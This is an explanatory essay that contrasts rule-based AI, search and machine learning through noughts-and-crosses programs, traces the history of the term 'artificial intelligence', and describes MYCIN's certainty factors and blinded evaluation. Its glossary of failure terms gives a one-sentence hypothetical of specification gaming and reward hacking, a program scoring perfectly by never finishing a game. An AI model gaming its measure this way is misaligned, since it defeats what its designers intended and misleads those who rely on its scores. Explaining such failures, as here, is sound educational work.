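# Machine Learning, Symbolic AI and Search: How the Approaches Differ and Why It Matters for Safety

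## Three ways to build an AI system: rules, search and learning

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of building machines to do things that require thought in people, such as diagnosing an infection, playing chess, steering a car or answering a question in English. Engineers have done this in three main ways: writing rules and facts for a program to apply, having a program generate and compare possible actions, and fitting models to data. The third approach now dominates, though many working systems contain some of each. The choice of approach matters for safety because it affects where a system's mistakes come from and what an engineer can inspect before anyone relies on it.

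*Symbolic AI*, also called logic-based or knowledge-based AI, covers systems that draw conclusions from explicit facts and rules that a person can read. In the classic case, people write the rules, and the system's behaviour follows directly from those rules. *Search* means finding a good action or answer by generating possibilities and comparing them, as a chess program does with moves. People still write a description of the task, such as which moves are legal and what counts as winning, but the program uses it to compute what to do in each position. *Machine learning* means adjusting a model using data or rewards to produce the system's behaviour, instead of writing that behaviour by hand.

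Noughts and crosses, or tic-tac-toe, is small enough to build all three ways. Number the squares 1 to 9 from the top left, and take this position, with x to move:

```
 x | 2 | o
 x | 5 | 6
 o | 8 | 9
```

x has squares 1 and 4, but o already sits on 7 and blocks that column. o has 3 and 7, and will win on the next turn by taking the centre.

### A ranked list of rules

*Tic-Tac-Toe Strategy* (Rapaport, 2002) lists six rules taken from an encyclopedia of computer science. A program that follows them checks the rules in order and plays the first one that applies. If it has two in a row, it completes the line. If the opponent has two in a row, it blocks. Otherwise it makes a fork, a move onto a square where two of its open lines cross, so that it threatens to win in two places at once. If it can't fork, it occupies the square where the opponent could. Failing that, it takes a vacant corner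 or, if there is none, any vacant square.

In the position above, x has no line to complete, so the blocking rule applies and x takes the centre. This also wins the game, because x now threatens both 4-5-6 and 1-5-9 and o can block only one. The blocking rule doesn't check for double threats, so the program makes the winning move only to block o.

Rapaport labels the list "for player X", who by convention moves first, and a second player who follows it can lose. Suppose the opponent opens on square 1. No line has two marks and neither side can fork yet, so the corner rule applies and the second player takes, say, square 3. The opponent plays 7, threatening the left column, and the second player must block on 4. The opponent then takes 9 and threatens both 5 and 8.

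Anyone can find this fault by tracing which rule fired. The list has no rule for taking the centre, so the obvious repair is to add one above the corner rule. That repair exposes another fault. Suppose the opponent holds 1 and 9 and the second player holds 5. The opponent could now fork on either 3 or 7, and the rules make the second player take one of them, say 3. This threatens to complete the diagonal, so the opponent must block on 7, but that block creates a fork because the opponent can then win on either 4 or 8.

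Harvey and Wright had the same problem when they wrote a rule program for the tic-tac-toe chapter of their textbook *Simply Scheme*. They replaced fork-blocking with a rule that makes two in a row, which forces the opponent to block. The rule is safe only if the forced block doesn't give the opponent a fork, but they didn't program that condition in full. They knew that the bad case arises only on the diagonals, so they put the diagonals last in the list of eight winning lines, in a different part of the program, and relied on the program to take the first suitable line it finds. The program plays well, but a later programmer who changes the list may break the strategy, and Harvey and Wright point out that hardly anyone hunting for the bug would think to look there.

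When a rule program makes a wrong move, it repeats that move every time the same conditions hold. The fault may be in the rule that fired, a missing rule, or the order of the rules, but rules can also depend on one another in ways that aren't visible in any single rule. Rules can solve tic-tac-toe completely. Pilgrim (1995) wrote a tic-tac-toe program to illustrate the design of expert systems and found that perfect play for either side takes at most seven rules.

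### Minimax search

A search program needs only the legal moves and a way to score a finished game (+1 if x has won, 0 for a draw and −1 if o has won), not advice about forks or corners. *Minimax* works backwards from those scores to the current position, giving each position a value. If x is to move, the value is the largest among the positions that x can reach. If o is to move, it is the smallest among the positions that o can reach, because o wants x to do badly. The program then plays a move that leads to a position with the same value as the current one.

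The University of Alberta's *tic-tac-toe game*, a page of course notes, uses the position above as its worked example. x has five moves:

| x plays | o's replies, and their value to x | Value of the move (the minimum) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 wins for o: −1 | −1 |
| 5 | 2: +1, 6: +1, 8: +1, 9: +1 | +1 |
| 6 | 5 wins for o: −1 | −1 |
| 8 | 5 wins for o: −1 | −1 |
| 9 | 5 wins for o: −1 | −1 |

After x takes the centre, o has four replies. x wins by taking 9 if o takes 6, and by taking 6 otherwise. The maximum of −1, +1, −1, −1 and −1 is +1, so x plays the centre. In each of the other four rows, a single reply is enough to determine the value. Once the program finds that o can win immediately, no other reply can lower the minimum, so it can skip the rest.

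Skipping branches that cannot change the choice of move greatly reduces the search. The tree of possible tic-tac-toe games has at most 986,410 nodes, since there are nine first moves, eight replies to each, and so on. The Alberta notes report that stopping as soon as a winning move is found reduces this to 129,988. *Alpha-beta search* goes further and abandons a branch as soon as it cannot beat a move already examined. If one move guarantees a score of 5, and the first reply to another move limits that move to 3, the program need not examine the other replies to it. Combining alpha-beta search with treating rotated and reflected boards as one leaves 3,025 positions. Chess and Go are far too large to search to the end, so programs for them stop early and guide the search with an *evaluation function*, a formula or network that scores how good a position or state is.

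Errors in search programs tend to be in the model of the task or in the scoring. The short program in the Alberta notes contains one, at least as printed. At each step it checks whether the player about to move has a completed line, but only the player who has just moved can have completed one. The program therefore detects most wins one move late, which raises the number of calls to 740,170. When x completes a line on the ninth and last square, there is no later move, so the program scores the win as a draw. It still correctly scores the empty board as a draw, so testing only that position would miss the error. Finding it would require checking the scores of positions near the end of the game against the rules.

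A correctly coded program can also rest on a wrong assumption. The game researcher Jesper Juul observes that his tic-tac-toe program assumes an opponent who makes no mistakes, and so does not play optimally against people. Minimax gives the same value to two moves that lead to a draw under perfect play, even if most people would blunder after one of them.

### MENACE, a learner made of matchboxes

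In 1961 the British computer scientist Donald Michie built a learning machine, the Matchbox Educable Noughts And Crosses Engine (MENACE), out of matchboxes and coloured beads. MENACE, described in *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning* (Michie, 1963), always moves first and has a box for each of the 287 different positions that the first player can meet, counting rotations and reflections as the same position. (Later descriptions usually give 304.) Each box holds beads whose colours stand for empty squares. The operator finds the box for the current position, shakes and tilts it, and plays the square that matches the first bead to reach a V-shaped partition at the front.

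The box for the opening move starts with four beads of each colour, the boxes for the second move with three, those for the third with two, and those for the fourth with one. After each game, the operator updates every box used. If MENACE lost, the operator removes the bead that was played. If it drew, the operator puts the bead back with one more of the same colour, and if it won, with three more. Because the later boxes hold fewer beads, adding or removing the same number changes their odds more. Michie intended this because he thought a late move was probably more responsible for the result.

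The example position comes at MENACE's third move, so its box starts with two beads for each of the five empty squares, and the chance of drawing a centre bead is 2 in 10. If a centre bead comes out and MENACE wins, the box then holds 5 centre beads among 13, and the chance rises to 38 per cent. A second win with the centre raises it to 8 in 16. If instead the first bead drawn is for square 2 and o takes the centre, the operator keeps that bead out of the box, and the chance of drawing a centre bead rises to 2 in 9. The operator makes these changes based on the results of games, and nothing in the machine defines a block or a fork.

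This is a small example of the *training loop*. A model with adjustable numbers produces an output, something scores it, and a fixed procedure adjusts the numbers to make better-scoring outputs more likely. This cycle repeats many times. In other systems, the numbers may be weights in a neural network, and the score may come from comparing the output with a correct answer instead of from the result of a game.

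MENACE's mistakes are legal moves that are poor and sometimes absurd, and it may make a good move the next time the same position comes up. The beads in the box show how likely each move is, but explaining why requires looking at the training. Michie also had a Pegasus 2 computer simulate the machine, with slightly different reinforcements, against an opponent that moved at random. Neither of two runs reached infallible play. He attributed this to reinforcements that were too strong, so that early luck led the program to "premature conclusions" that it never fully lost.

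Oliver Child, a high-school student who built his own copy, describes a related problem in *Menace*, an article in the mathematics magazine Chalkdust. After hundreds of games against a random player, his machine sometimes made "irrational moves". The random player had often failed to block, so bad moves had led to wins and earned beads. Child then trained the machine against a perfect player. It lost so often that some boxes ran out of beads, including the box for the empty board. He had to refill that box with a larger number of beads, which slowed the learning.

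Both of Child's troubles come from the credit assignment problem, in which the learner gets one score for a whole game and has to divide it among individual moves. Hocquette and Muggleton (2019), in *Can Meta-Interpretive Learning outperform Deep Reinforcement Learning of Evaluable Game strategies?*, prove that if the learner beats an opponent who plays perfectly, every move the learner made was sound, since such an opponent never gives back an advantage. That guarantee fails against a random opponent, and rewarding every move of a won game then rewards some mistakes. Because the learner can't beat a perfect opponent from an empty board, Hocquette and Muggleton started their games after each side had made one move, from 12 positions of which 7 were winnable.

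Child could also have corrected a bad move by opening the box for that position and removing the beads for that move. This is possible only because MENACE has a separate box for every position, which is also why nothing it learns in one box carries over to another.

### Readable and learned are different questions

People wrote the ranked list and anyone can read it, whereas MENACE's bead counts came from play and mean little to a reader. The two properties occur together often enough that textbooks treat them as one. For example, an AI course page from Oregon State University describes symbolic AI as "rational, rule-based, logic-based, hand-coded" and contrasts it with "learning-based" AI. But "rule-based" describes the form of a system's knowledge, while "hand-coded" describes where that knowledge came from.

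Michie kept these apart. In a later part of the same series, *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning*, Michie (1982) defined machine learning as the "modification or creation by program of stored information structures" that makes the information more accurate, larger in amount, or cheaper or faster to deliver. He treated intelligibility to the user as a further aim. In *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI*, Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026) likewise place systems on separate scales for representation and learning. The representation scale runs from the hidden states of a neural network to formal logic.

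Two long-established methods learn rules that people can read. A *decision tree* is a branching series of questions about a case, which a learning program picks using examples. *Inductive logic programming* starts from background knowledge and a set of positive and negative examples. It looks for logical rules that, combined with the background knowledge, imply all of the positive examples and none of the negative ones. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, used such a program, MIPlain, on noughts and crosses. A pair here means two of one player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. MIPlain learned from play that x can force a win by any move that leaves x with exactly two pairs and o with none. In the example position, taking the centre does this by giving x pairs on 4-5-6 and 1-5-9. Unlike the hand-written blocking rule,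 the learned rule identifies the feature that makes this a winning move.

People still shaped what MIPlain learned, because Ai and colleagues gave it the concepts of a move, a won board and the number of pairs. MIGO, an earlier system by Hocquette and Muggleton, was not given the number of pairs and learned a more roundabout rule: make a move after which the opponent can neither win immediately nor stop you from winning. MIGO also learned good play in fewer games than MENACE and two other reward-based learners, one of them a neural network. That comparison is slightly unfair, because MIGO started with a definition of winning from which it could extract the idea of squares in a line, while the others were given no information about the board's geometry.

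A readable form also doesn't guarantee that anyone understands the contents. Ai and colleagues recount that chess experts had difficulty with an early decision tree for endgames because it was so complex. They also ran trials in which people learned a disguised version of noughts and crosses, some with explanations drawn from machine-learned rules. The explanations helped when the rules were short and easy to carry out, but otherwise people who received them did worse than those who learned unaided.

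Crossing the two questions gives four kinds of system, and noughts and crosses has an example of each:

| | People wrote it | A program learned it |
|---|---|---|
| **Readable rules** | Rapaport's ranked list | MIPlain's rule about pairs |
| **Numbers** | A score for each square by the lines through it: centre 4, corner 3, edge 2 | MENACE's bead counts |

### Neural networks, language models and statistics

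Most machine learning in the news belongs in the bottom right of that table. A *neural network* is a learned model made of layers of simple numerical units, and its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. *Between the Booms*, by the historian Thomas Haigh in Communications of the ACM, describes an early one, Frank Rosenblatt's Mark I Perceptron of the late 1950s, which passed the image from a 400-pixel camera through 512 adjustable weights to eight outputs. *Deep learning* uses networks with many layers between input and output. It depends on backpropagation, a method that became widely known in 1986 and uses the error at the output to work out how to adjust the weights in every layer. *Reinforcement learning* is learning from rewards, and MENACE is an early example. Deep reinforcement learning replaces Michie's boxes with a neural network, so experience in one position can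 affect play in others. A modern *language model* is a neural network that developers train on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. They usually then train it further, including with reinforcement learning. Haigh notes that the weights in such systems have no documented correspondence to specific pieces of knowledge.

Statisticians also fit models to samples and apply them to new cases, and no clear line separates statistics from machine learning. In the 1970s, a group at IBM built speech recognition using the probabilities of one English word following another. Its data included 100 million words of legal documents, and the group did not call its work AI. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang has suggested that "applied statistics" would have been a better name for AI from the start. Haigh agrees that this describes most current systems, but objects that the dominant approaches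 from the 1960s to the 1980s owed nothing to statistics; Rapaport's list contains no probabilities.

### Terms for failure and assurance

Many real systems combine these approaches. A *hybrid system* joins learned parts with rules or search. One that joins neural networks to symbolic reasoning is usually called *neurosymbolic*.

Some kinds of failure have names. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model learned from and the situations it meets in use, as when Child's machine trained against random opponents and then had to play Child. An *adversarial input* is an input or opponent strategy chosen to make a system fail, such as a corner opening against a second player known to follow Rapaport's list. *Specification gaming* means scoring well on the stated measure in a way its designers did not intend. For example, a program penalized only for losing games could earn a perfect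 score by never finishing one. When the measure is a training reward, people call this *reward hacking*.

A *specification* is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do, for example that it must never lose at noughts and crosses, whichever side it plays. *Assurance* is the evidence and argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a system, or a model of it, meets a specification in every case the proof covers. *Model checking* is a type of formal verification that automatically explores every state a finite model of a program can reach. A noughts-and-crosses board has at most 19,683 arrangements of marks, so a computer can check them all.

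A *safety net* is a separate, simpler component that checks or overrides a system while it is running. Engineers also call it a runtime monitor or a shield. Chiatti and colleagues describe shields that give zero probability to any output that may break a given constraint. MENACE's operator could do the same before each draw by removing the beads for any moves that would let the opponent win on the next turn, as long as another move would prevent it. A *harness* is the ordinary code around a language model. It supplies the model's inputs, memory and tools, and carries out its actions. For example, if the model outputs a database query, the harness runs it and returns the result to the model as new input.

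## How the meaning of "artificial intelligence" has changed since 1955

Neural networks are now the main thing people mean by "artificial intelligence", but the field left them out for much of the 1970s and 1980s, although they had been part of it at the start. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) suggested that ten people spend two months in the summer of 1956 at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, working on machines that could use language, form concepts and improve themselves. The proposal gave the field its name, and its seven topics touch on rules, search and learning. On language, the four proposers speculated that much of human thought consists of manipulating words according to rules. Their third topic was "Neuron Nets". Marvin Minsky had already built a machine to simulate learning in nerve nets,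 and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM had worked on simulating such nets. Under the fourth topic, they considered solving a problem by trying every possible answer in order, the crudest kind of search, and wanted a theory of efficiency that would rule it out.

John McCarthy, who coined the name, wrote in 1988 that he had wanted to get away from cybernetics, the study of feedback and control in animals and machines, and to avoid having to accept its leading figure, Norbert Wiener, as a guru. *Neurons spike back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) quotes that remark and argues that McCarthy and Minsky chose the name to oppose the neural-network research that had grown up with cybernetics. The 1955 list of topics counts against this, because it included neural networks. McCarthy's complaint was about feedback, and neural networks lost their place in AI only over the next fifteen years or so.

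### From neuron nets to expert systems

In 1956 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in logic. They later argued that brains and computers are both machines for processing symbols. This view attracted funding, and according to Cardon and colleagues, a small circle at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford received 75 per cent of the AI research funding that the US Air Force and the military research agency ARPA granted between 1964 and 1974.

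In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book on the limits of networks with a single layer of adjustable weights, like Rosenblatt's Perceptron. The standard example is the "exclusive or" function, which requires a unit with two inputs, each 0 or 1, to switch on only when exactly one input is 1. The unit multiplies the inputs by weights *a* and *b*, adds the results, and switches on if the sum exceeds a threshold *t*. When both inputs are 0 the sum is 0 and the unit must stay off, so *t* is at least 0. When only one input is 1 the unit must switch on, so *a* and *b* must each exceed *t*. But then *a* + *b* exceeds 2*t*, which is at least *t*, so the unit also switches on when both inputs are 1. Therefore no choice of weights and threshold lets the unit compute the function.

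Adding a layer does avoid it, but researchers then needed a way to train the extra layer, and backpropagation became widely known only in 1986. Rosenblatt died in 1971, and funding for neural networks dried up. Haigh found in his history for Communications of the ACM that by the 1980s AI textbooks no longer covered them. Researchers continued the work in engineering schools and psychology departments, often under the name "pattern recognition". Haigh cites another historian, Aaron Mendon-Plasek, who argues that pattern recognition had always had its own research community. If so, it was more a separate field that AI researchers stopped counting as AI than a branch of AI that they expelled.

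In the 1980s, the public took "artificial intelligence" to mean the *expert system*, a program that holds a specialist's knowledge as a long list of IF–THEN rules and has a separate part, the inference engine, to decide which rules to apply and when. MYCIN, which gave medical advice, was the model for many of them. XCON helped customers of the computer maker DEC configure their machines, and DELTA diagnosed faults in locomotives. The market collapsed at the end of the decade, partly because vendors also had to sell expensive specialised workstations just as ordinary personal computers were improving. Attendance at AI conferences fell from a peak in 1986 to a low around 1999.

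Rule-based software stayed in use. Haigh describes how the same basic idea reappeared in the 1990s as "business logic", the part of a company's software that applies its rules, and how rule-based automation became central to network security. A program that an insurer might have bought as AI in 1985 was considered ordinary software ten years later, even though it worked the same way.

### Probability, and neural networks under other names

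AI researchers meanwhile took up probability. The landmark usually cited is Judea Pearl's 1988 book on Bayesian networks, which link beliefs to observations and update the strength of each belief as data arrive. In Pearl's version, human experts define the links, so people can trace the chain of reasons behind a conclusion. AI became more statistical, but people could still read the knowledge in its systems. *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig that became standard after 1995, emphasized these methods and covered neural networks in one of its 27 chapters.

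Whether work was called AI depended little on the technique. IBM's speech group did not call its statistical work AI, although ARPA classed its own speech-recognition programme of the 1970s as AI. By 1984 the IBM group's system could reliably transcribe speech drawn from a 5,000-word vocabulary, though each sentence took a mainframe all night to process. In 2011 another IBM system, Watson, which was presented to the public as AI, won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* by finding phrases in its database that were statistically similar to the clue.

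Neural networks also came back under other names. In 1986 a group that included Geoffrey Hinton and David Rumelhart called its approach "parallel distributed processing" because the older word for neural-network research, "connectionism", had a bad reputation. Later the usual label was "machine learning". The main neural-network conference, founded in 1987, grew much larger than the main AI conference. Michael Wooldridge, who chaired the leading European AI conference in 2011, tried to recruit machine-learning specialists to its programme committee, but few were interested.

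Machine-learning researchers did not always welcome neural networks either. From the 1990s, many preferred support-vector machines, whose training problem is *convex*, meaning that a procedure that keeps reducing the error will reach the best solution. Training a neural network can instead stop at a poor solution that small changes don't improve. Researchers told Cardon and colleagues that reviewers had rejected neural-network papers for this reason for years. In 2007, after another round of rejections, the remaining neural-network enthusiasts held their own meeting alongside the main conference and transported participants to it.

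The turning point came in 2012, when Hinton and two students entered a deep network called AlexNet in ImageNet, a contest in labelling photographs. One computer-vision researcher recalled that the best rival systems had error rates of about 27 per cent, compared with 17 per cent for AlexNet. Heavy investment followed, and people began to use the term "artificial intelligence" again, first for deep learning generally and then increasingly for language models.

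### What citation counts show

Cardon and colleagues tried to measure these changes. In February 2018 they searched Web of Science, an index of academic publications, and found 65,522 publications using symbolic terms such as "expert system", "theorem prover" and "minimax", and 106,278 using neural-network terms such as "perceptron", "backprop" and "deep learning". They plotted the ratio between the numbers of cited publications in the two sets from 1935 to 2005, adjusting for the size of the index. Neural networks led at first, in the years of cybernetics. Symbolic work led from the mid-1960s to the early 1990s, and neural networks led again from the mid-1990s.

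That last date seems to conflict with the interviews, in which 1995 to 2007 was a bad time for neural networks. Both could be right, because the ratio also rises when symbolic work shrinks, and the search would count work by engineers and chemists who used neural networks as a tool, whatever AI researchers thought of them. The study counts minimax and tree search as symbolic, so it cannot separate rules from search. Its neural-network list has no terms for support-vector machines, decision trees or the models that IBM used for speech, so much of machine learning falls outside both lists. Since neither list contains the words "artificial intelligence", the chart tracks the techniques rather than use of the name.

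A second map tracks the term "artificial intelligence" more closely. It takes the 100 authors cited most in 27,656 publications that mention the term, and links those whom the same publications often cite together. A clustering algorithm split the network in two. One cluster contains McCarthy, Minsky, Newell and Simon. The other contains Hinton, Rumelhart and Yann LeCun, another pioneer of deep learning, but also Leo Breiman, known for decision trees, and Vladimir Vapnik, known for support-vector machines. The division therefore seems to be between symbolic AI and machine learning in general. The map pools all years together, so it doesn't show when the change happened.

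### Why the methods and the name moved

Better results largely explain why researchers changed their methods. In 2009 Hinton and two graduate students spent a summer applying neural networks to speech transcription at Microsoft, and within months they had matched a system that had taken the company more than a decade to build. Results explain less well why these methods came to be called artificial intelligence, since neural networks were reading cheques commercially from 1996 and for years afterwards people still promoted them as machine learning or big data.

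Many of the results depended on greater computing power and more data. LeCun worked with 9,298 handwritten postcode digits in the late 1980s, while ImageNet grew to 14 million labelled pictures. By 2009 graphics chips could train a network up to 70 times faster. The researcher who described the 2012 contest also remembered someone asking LeCun whether the winning networks differed fundamentally from the ones he had invented in the 1980s, and LeCun replying that they were exactly the same. The story is second-hand, and LeCun was enjoying being proved right. His answer also leaves out real changes in technique, such as switching off random units during training to stop a network from merely memorising its examples. Still, it fits the rest of the evidence that an old idea worked once there was enough data and computing power.

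Funding and reputation help explain when researchers used the name "artificial intelligence" and when they avoided it. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM), Haigh calls AI a brand that its founders invented to win money for the Dartmouth workshop. After the expert-system market failed, the name put off investors, so both rule programmers and neural-network researchers had reason to avoid it. It became useful again when money returned. This explanation works less well for the period before the late 1980s. Cardon and colleagues describe an earlier slump in the 1970s, after machine translation and other projects had disappointed their sponsors, but Haigh argues that the AI community grew steadily through that decade.

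Computer scientists also complain that people stop calling a problem AI as soon as a program solves it, which is sometimes called the AI effect. The history above gives this only weak support. People stopped calling rule systems AI when the market for them collapsed, whether or not the systems had solved the problems they were built for. IBM avoided the term for speech recognition long before that problem was solved, then used it for Watson when Watson succeeded. Language models are still called AI even though they have improved.

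### "The Bitter Lesson" and its critics

The best-known argument about why methods changed is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. Sutton starts from the falling cost of computation. The available computing power looks fixed over a single research project, so researchers improve a system by building in what they know about the task. This is satisfying and helps for a while, but the gains eventually stop, and a more general method that can use the extra computation overtakes the system. Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

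Sutton names search and learning as the two kinds of method that keep improving with more computation. He divides the methods differently from Cardon and colleagues, who count minimax as symbolic. Sutton groups search with learning because the machine does the work in both, and he opposes knowledge that people have put in by hand. His essay is short, and he cites only cases in which the general method won, without looking for cases in which built-in knowledge lasted.

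The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within about a week in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that AI still relied on human knowledge, now supplied in different ways. Image-labelling networks use convolution, a structure people designed so that a network can recognise an object anywhere in the picture. People also choose the architecture and training procedure, and put knowledge into the labels. Where they leave something out, the system can fail in ways no person would. Brooks's example is a network trained for autonomous driving that mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. He thought it lacked colour constancy, the ability to recognise a surface's colour under different lighting, and so could not use the fact that stop signs are red.

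Sutton had conceded part of this in his essay, where he wrote that modern vision networks still use convolution and certain kinds of invariance. He and Brooks disagree about how much design remains and whether it will shrink. Brooks also argued that a method should be judged by all the resources it uses, including data, electricity and human ingenuity, and that ever-larger training runs were "not a sustainable model" for progress. He was right about the expense. Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, put the investment in scaling at around half a trillion dollars. But companies paid it, and their systems kept improving. Sutton has since said that he was surprised by how well neural networks handle language.

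Language models are an awkward case for Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson". Its admirers cite it as a reason to build larger models, yet these models learn from text that people wrote. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised this problem with Sutton in a September 2025 interview, *Richard Sutton*. Sutton answered that language models use massive computation but also put in a lot of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from the results of their own actions to overtake them, which would be another instance of the lesson. Patel saw no reason why such learning could not start from a language model, and pointed out that models trained with rewards had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics is closer to planning, because a machine can compute the consequences of its steps, whereas it has to learn how the physical world responds.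 He added that researchers who start with human knowledge tend to get locked into it, though he admitted that he was guessing at the reason.

On this reading, the lesson holds whether language models keep succeeding, which would count as a success for computation, or are replaced, which would count as another failure of relying on human knowledge. The lesson therefore does little to help predict which system will succeed. In the same interview, Sutton called it an observation about one period of 70 years, which need not hold for the next 70.

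The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of deep learning, welcomed Sutton's doubts. In *Game over for pure LLMs*, he wrote that Sutton had "gotten off the bus" and repeated his view that Sutton's 2019 essay was overstated. But Marcus and Sutton propose nearly opposite remedies. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus reject the idea that scaling is enough and want to join neural networks to symbolic reasoning. Sutton told Patel that search and learning had "just won the day" against symbolic methods, and he wants systems to contain less human knowledge than language models do now.

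A survey suggests that many researchers shared the doubts about scale. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, collected 475 responses for a report on the future of AI research. Of the respondents, 67 per cent worked mainly in academia and 19 per cent in corporate research, and about a fifth of all respondents were students (AAAI, 2025). The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that 76 per cent thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence, roughly a system as capable as a person across most tasks. It also reported that 60 per cent expected human-like reasoning to need methods that were at least half symbolic.

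The respondents gave these opinions in early 2025 or before. They belong to a community in which symbolic AI was long dominant, and at most a small part of the sample works at companies that train the largest models. The 60 per cent figure also depends on what respondents took "symbolic" to mean. Anyone who counted search as symbolic, as Cardon and colleagues did, could have given that answer and still agreed with Sutton.

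## MYCIN: a medical adviser made of rules

In the 1970s, a group at Stanford University built MYCIN to advise doctors on serious infections. It became the model for many later expert systems. Doctors often have to choose drugs for such infections before the laboratory has identified the organism, and the group had found considerable evidence that they often chose badly. Edward Shortliffe, a medical student, wrote the first version for his dissertation. He got the medical knowledge from two physicians, Stanley Cohen and Stanton Axline, and many of the AI ideas from the computer scientist Bruce Buchanan. MYCIN first covered blood infections and was later extended to meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord.

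### From a question back to the evidence

Each of MYCIN's rules links conditions to a conclusion. Given evidence for A and for B, the program infers some evidence for C. The rules make up the *knowledge base*, and the inference engine has no medical content of its own. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of the builders' book about the project, describes two ways to link rules together. *Forward chaining* starts from the known facts and draws the conclusions that follow. MYCIN mainly used *backward chaining*, which starts from a question and looks for rules that could answer it. It then looks for rules that could establish the conditions of those rules, and continues until it reaches facts that it has to ask for.

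Here are three simplified rules, with invented numbers:

1. IF the patient has bacterial meningitis and purpura (purple spots caused by bleeding under the skin), THEN there is evidence (0.6) that the organism is meningococcus.
2. IF the spinal fluid is cloudy, THEN there is evidence (0.8) that the patient has bacterial meningitis.
3. IF the patient lives in crowded quarters, THEN there is evidence (0.3) that the organism is meningococcus.

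To find out whether the organism is meningococcus, the program tries rule 1. That rule depends on whether the patient has bacterial meningitis, which hasn't been established yet, so the program looks for a rule that concludes this and finds rule 2. Rule 2 depends on whether the spinal fluid is cloudy. No rule concludes that, so the program asks the doctor. If the answer supports meningitis, the program returns to rule 1 and asks about purpura, then moves to rule 3 and asks about living conditions. The program can therefore trace the purpose of every question.

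### Certainty factors

The number in each rule is a *certainty factor* (CF), which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how much the evidence should lower or raise belief in the conclusion. A positive factor is roughly the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes. If an organism has a probability of 0.2 before the evidence and 0.68 after it, the doubt has fallen by 60 per cent, from 0.8 to 0.32, so the factor is 0.6.

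Suppose the doctor answers yes to all three questions. Rule 2 gives bacterial meningitis a factor of 0.8. Rule 1 needs both meningitis, at 0.8, and purpura, which the doctor has seen and which therefore counts as 1. MYCIN takes the smaller of the two and multiplies it by the rule's own factor, so rule 1 supports meningococcus at 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Rule 3 supports it at 0.3. The formula for combining two positive factors is:

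CF = CF1 + CF2(1 − CF1) = 0.48 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.48) = 0.636

The second rule removes 30 per cent of the doubt that the first one left. The order of the rules makes no difference, and the total can't exceed 1.

MYCIN also had a cut-off at 0.2. If the spinal fluid had supported meningitis no more strongly than that, the program would have dropped rule 1 without asking about purpura. The cut-off shortened consultations and stopped MYCIN from treating a sick patient for almost every possible disease. Of the 120 organisms on its list, perhaps half a dozen might have enough evidence for them in one case to need treatment, and MYCIN recommended drugs to cover all of those.

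### The blinded evaluation

The best evidence of MYCIN's competence comes from a test that Yu, Fagan and colleagues reported in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, first published in the Journal of the American Medical Association in 1979. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods or its meningitis rules picked ten difficult cases from a county hospital's records, which had to include tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial meningitis. Five infectious-disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries that supplied MYCIN's input. With MYCIN's prescriptions and the treatments the patients had actually received, there were ten sets in all.

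Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on managing meningitis, then judged the prescriptions. They received them in random order and a standard format, and did not know that one prescriber was a program. Each judge first wrote a recommendation for the case and then rated each prescription as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. The first two ratings count as acceptable in this table:

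| Prescriber | Share of 80 ratings that were acceptable | Cases (of 10) acceptable to most judges | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists | 42.5% to 62.5% | 3 to 5 | 0 or 1 each |
| Research fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Doctors who treated the patients | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

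MYCIN led the best-rated specialist by only two ratings out of 80, which is better evidence that it matched the specialists than that it beat them. The treating doctors also missed no organism, but they did it by prescribing broadly. In eight cases they gave two or three drugs, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough. MYCIN was more selective, which also explains the three cases in which most judges did not approve of its advice. Each time it prescribed penicillin alone, while many or most of the judges wanted two drugs until the organism was known.

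Ten cases is a small sample, as Yu and colleagues acknowledged. The test also started from summaries that people had prepared, so it measured the choice of treatment but not whether a busy doctor would notice the right signs and enter them correctly.

### Why hospitals did not use it

The builders had planned a trial on hospital wards but never ran it. They retired the infectious-disease knowledge base in 1978, the year before the journal published the evaluation. In *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of their book, they mostly blame the way doctors had to use the program. Doctors usually had to type answers to 50 or 60 questions per consultation, and the number grew with the knowledge base. Some of the answers were already stored on other computers in the same building. Doctors couldn't enter an important fact until MYCIN asked about it. Calling a specialist was easier,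 and many doctors disliked having to ask a machine for help.

Part of this burden came from an early decision to have the program question the doctor. The group had first wanted a program that would watch prescriptions and warn of bad ones, using data from the pharmacy, the clinical laboratory and the bacteriology laboratory. Questioning the doctor let the group avoid linking the computers in those three places. The evaluation gives little evidence about why MYCIN failed to reach the wards, since nobody in it had to sit through a consultation with a patient waiting.

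### Gaps, interactions and the cost of knowledge

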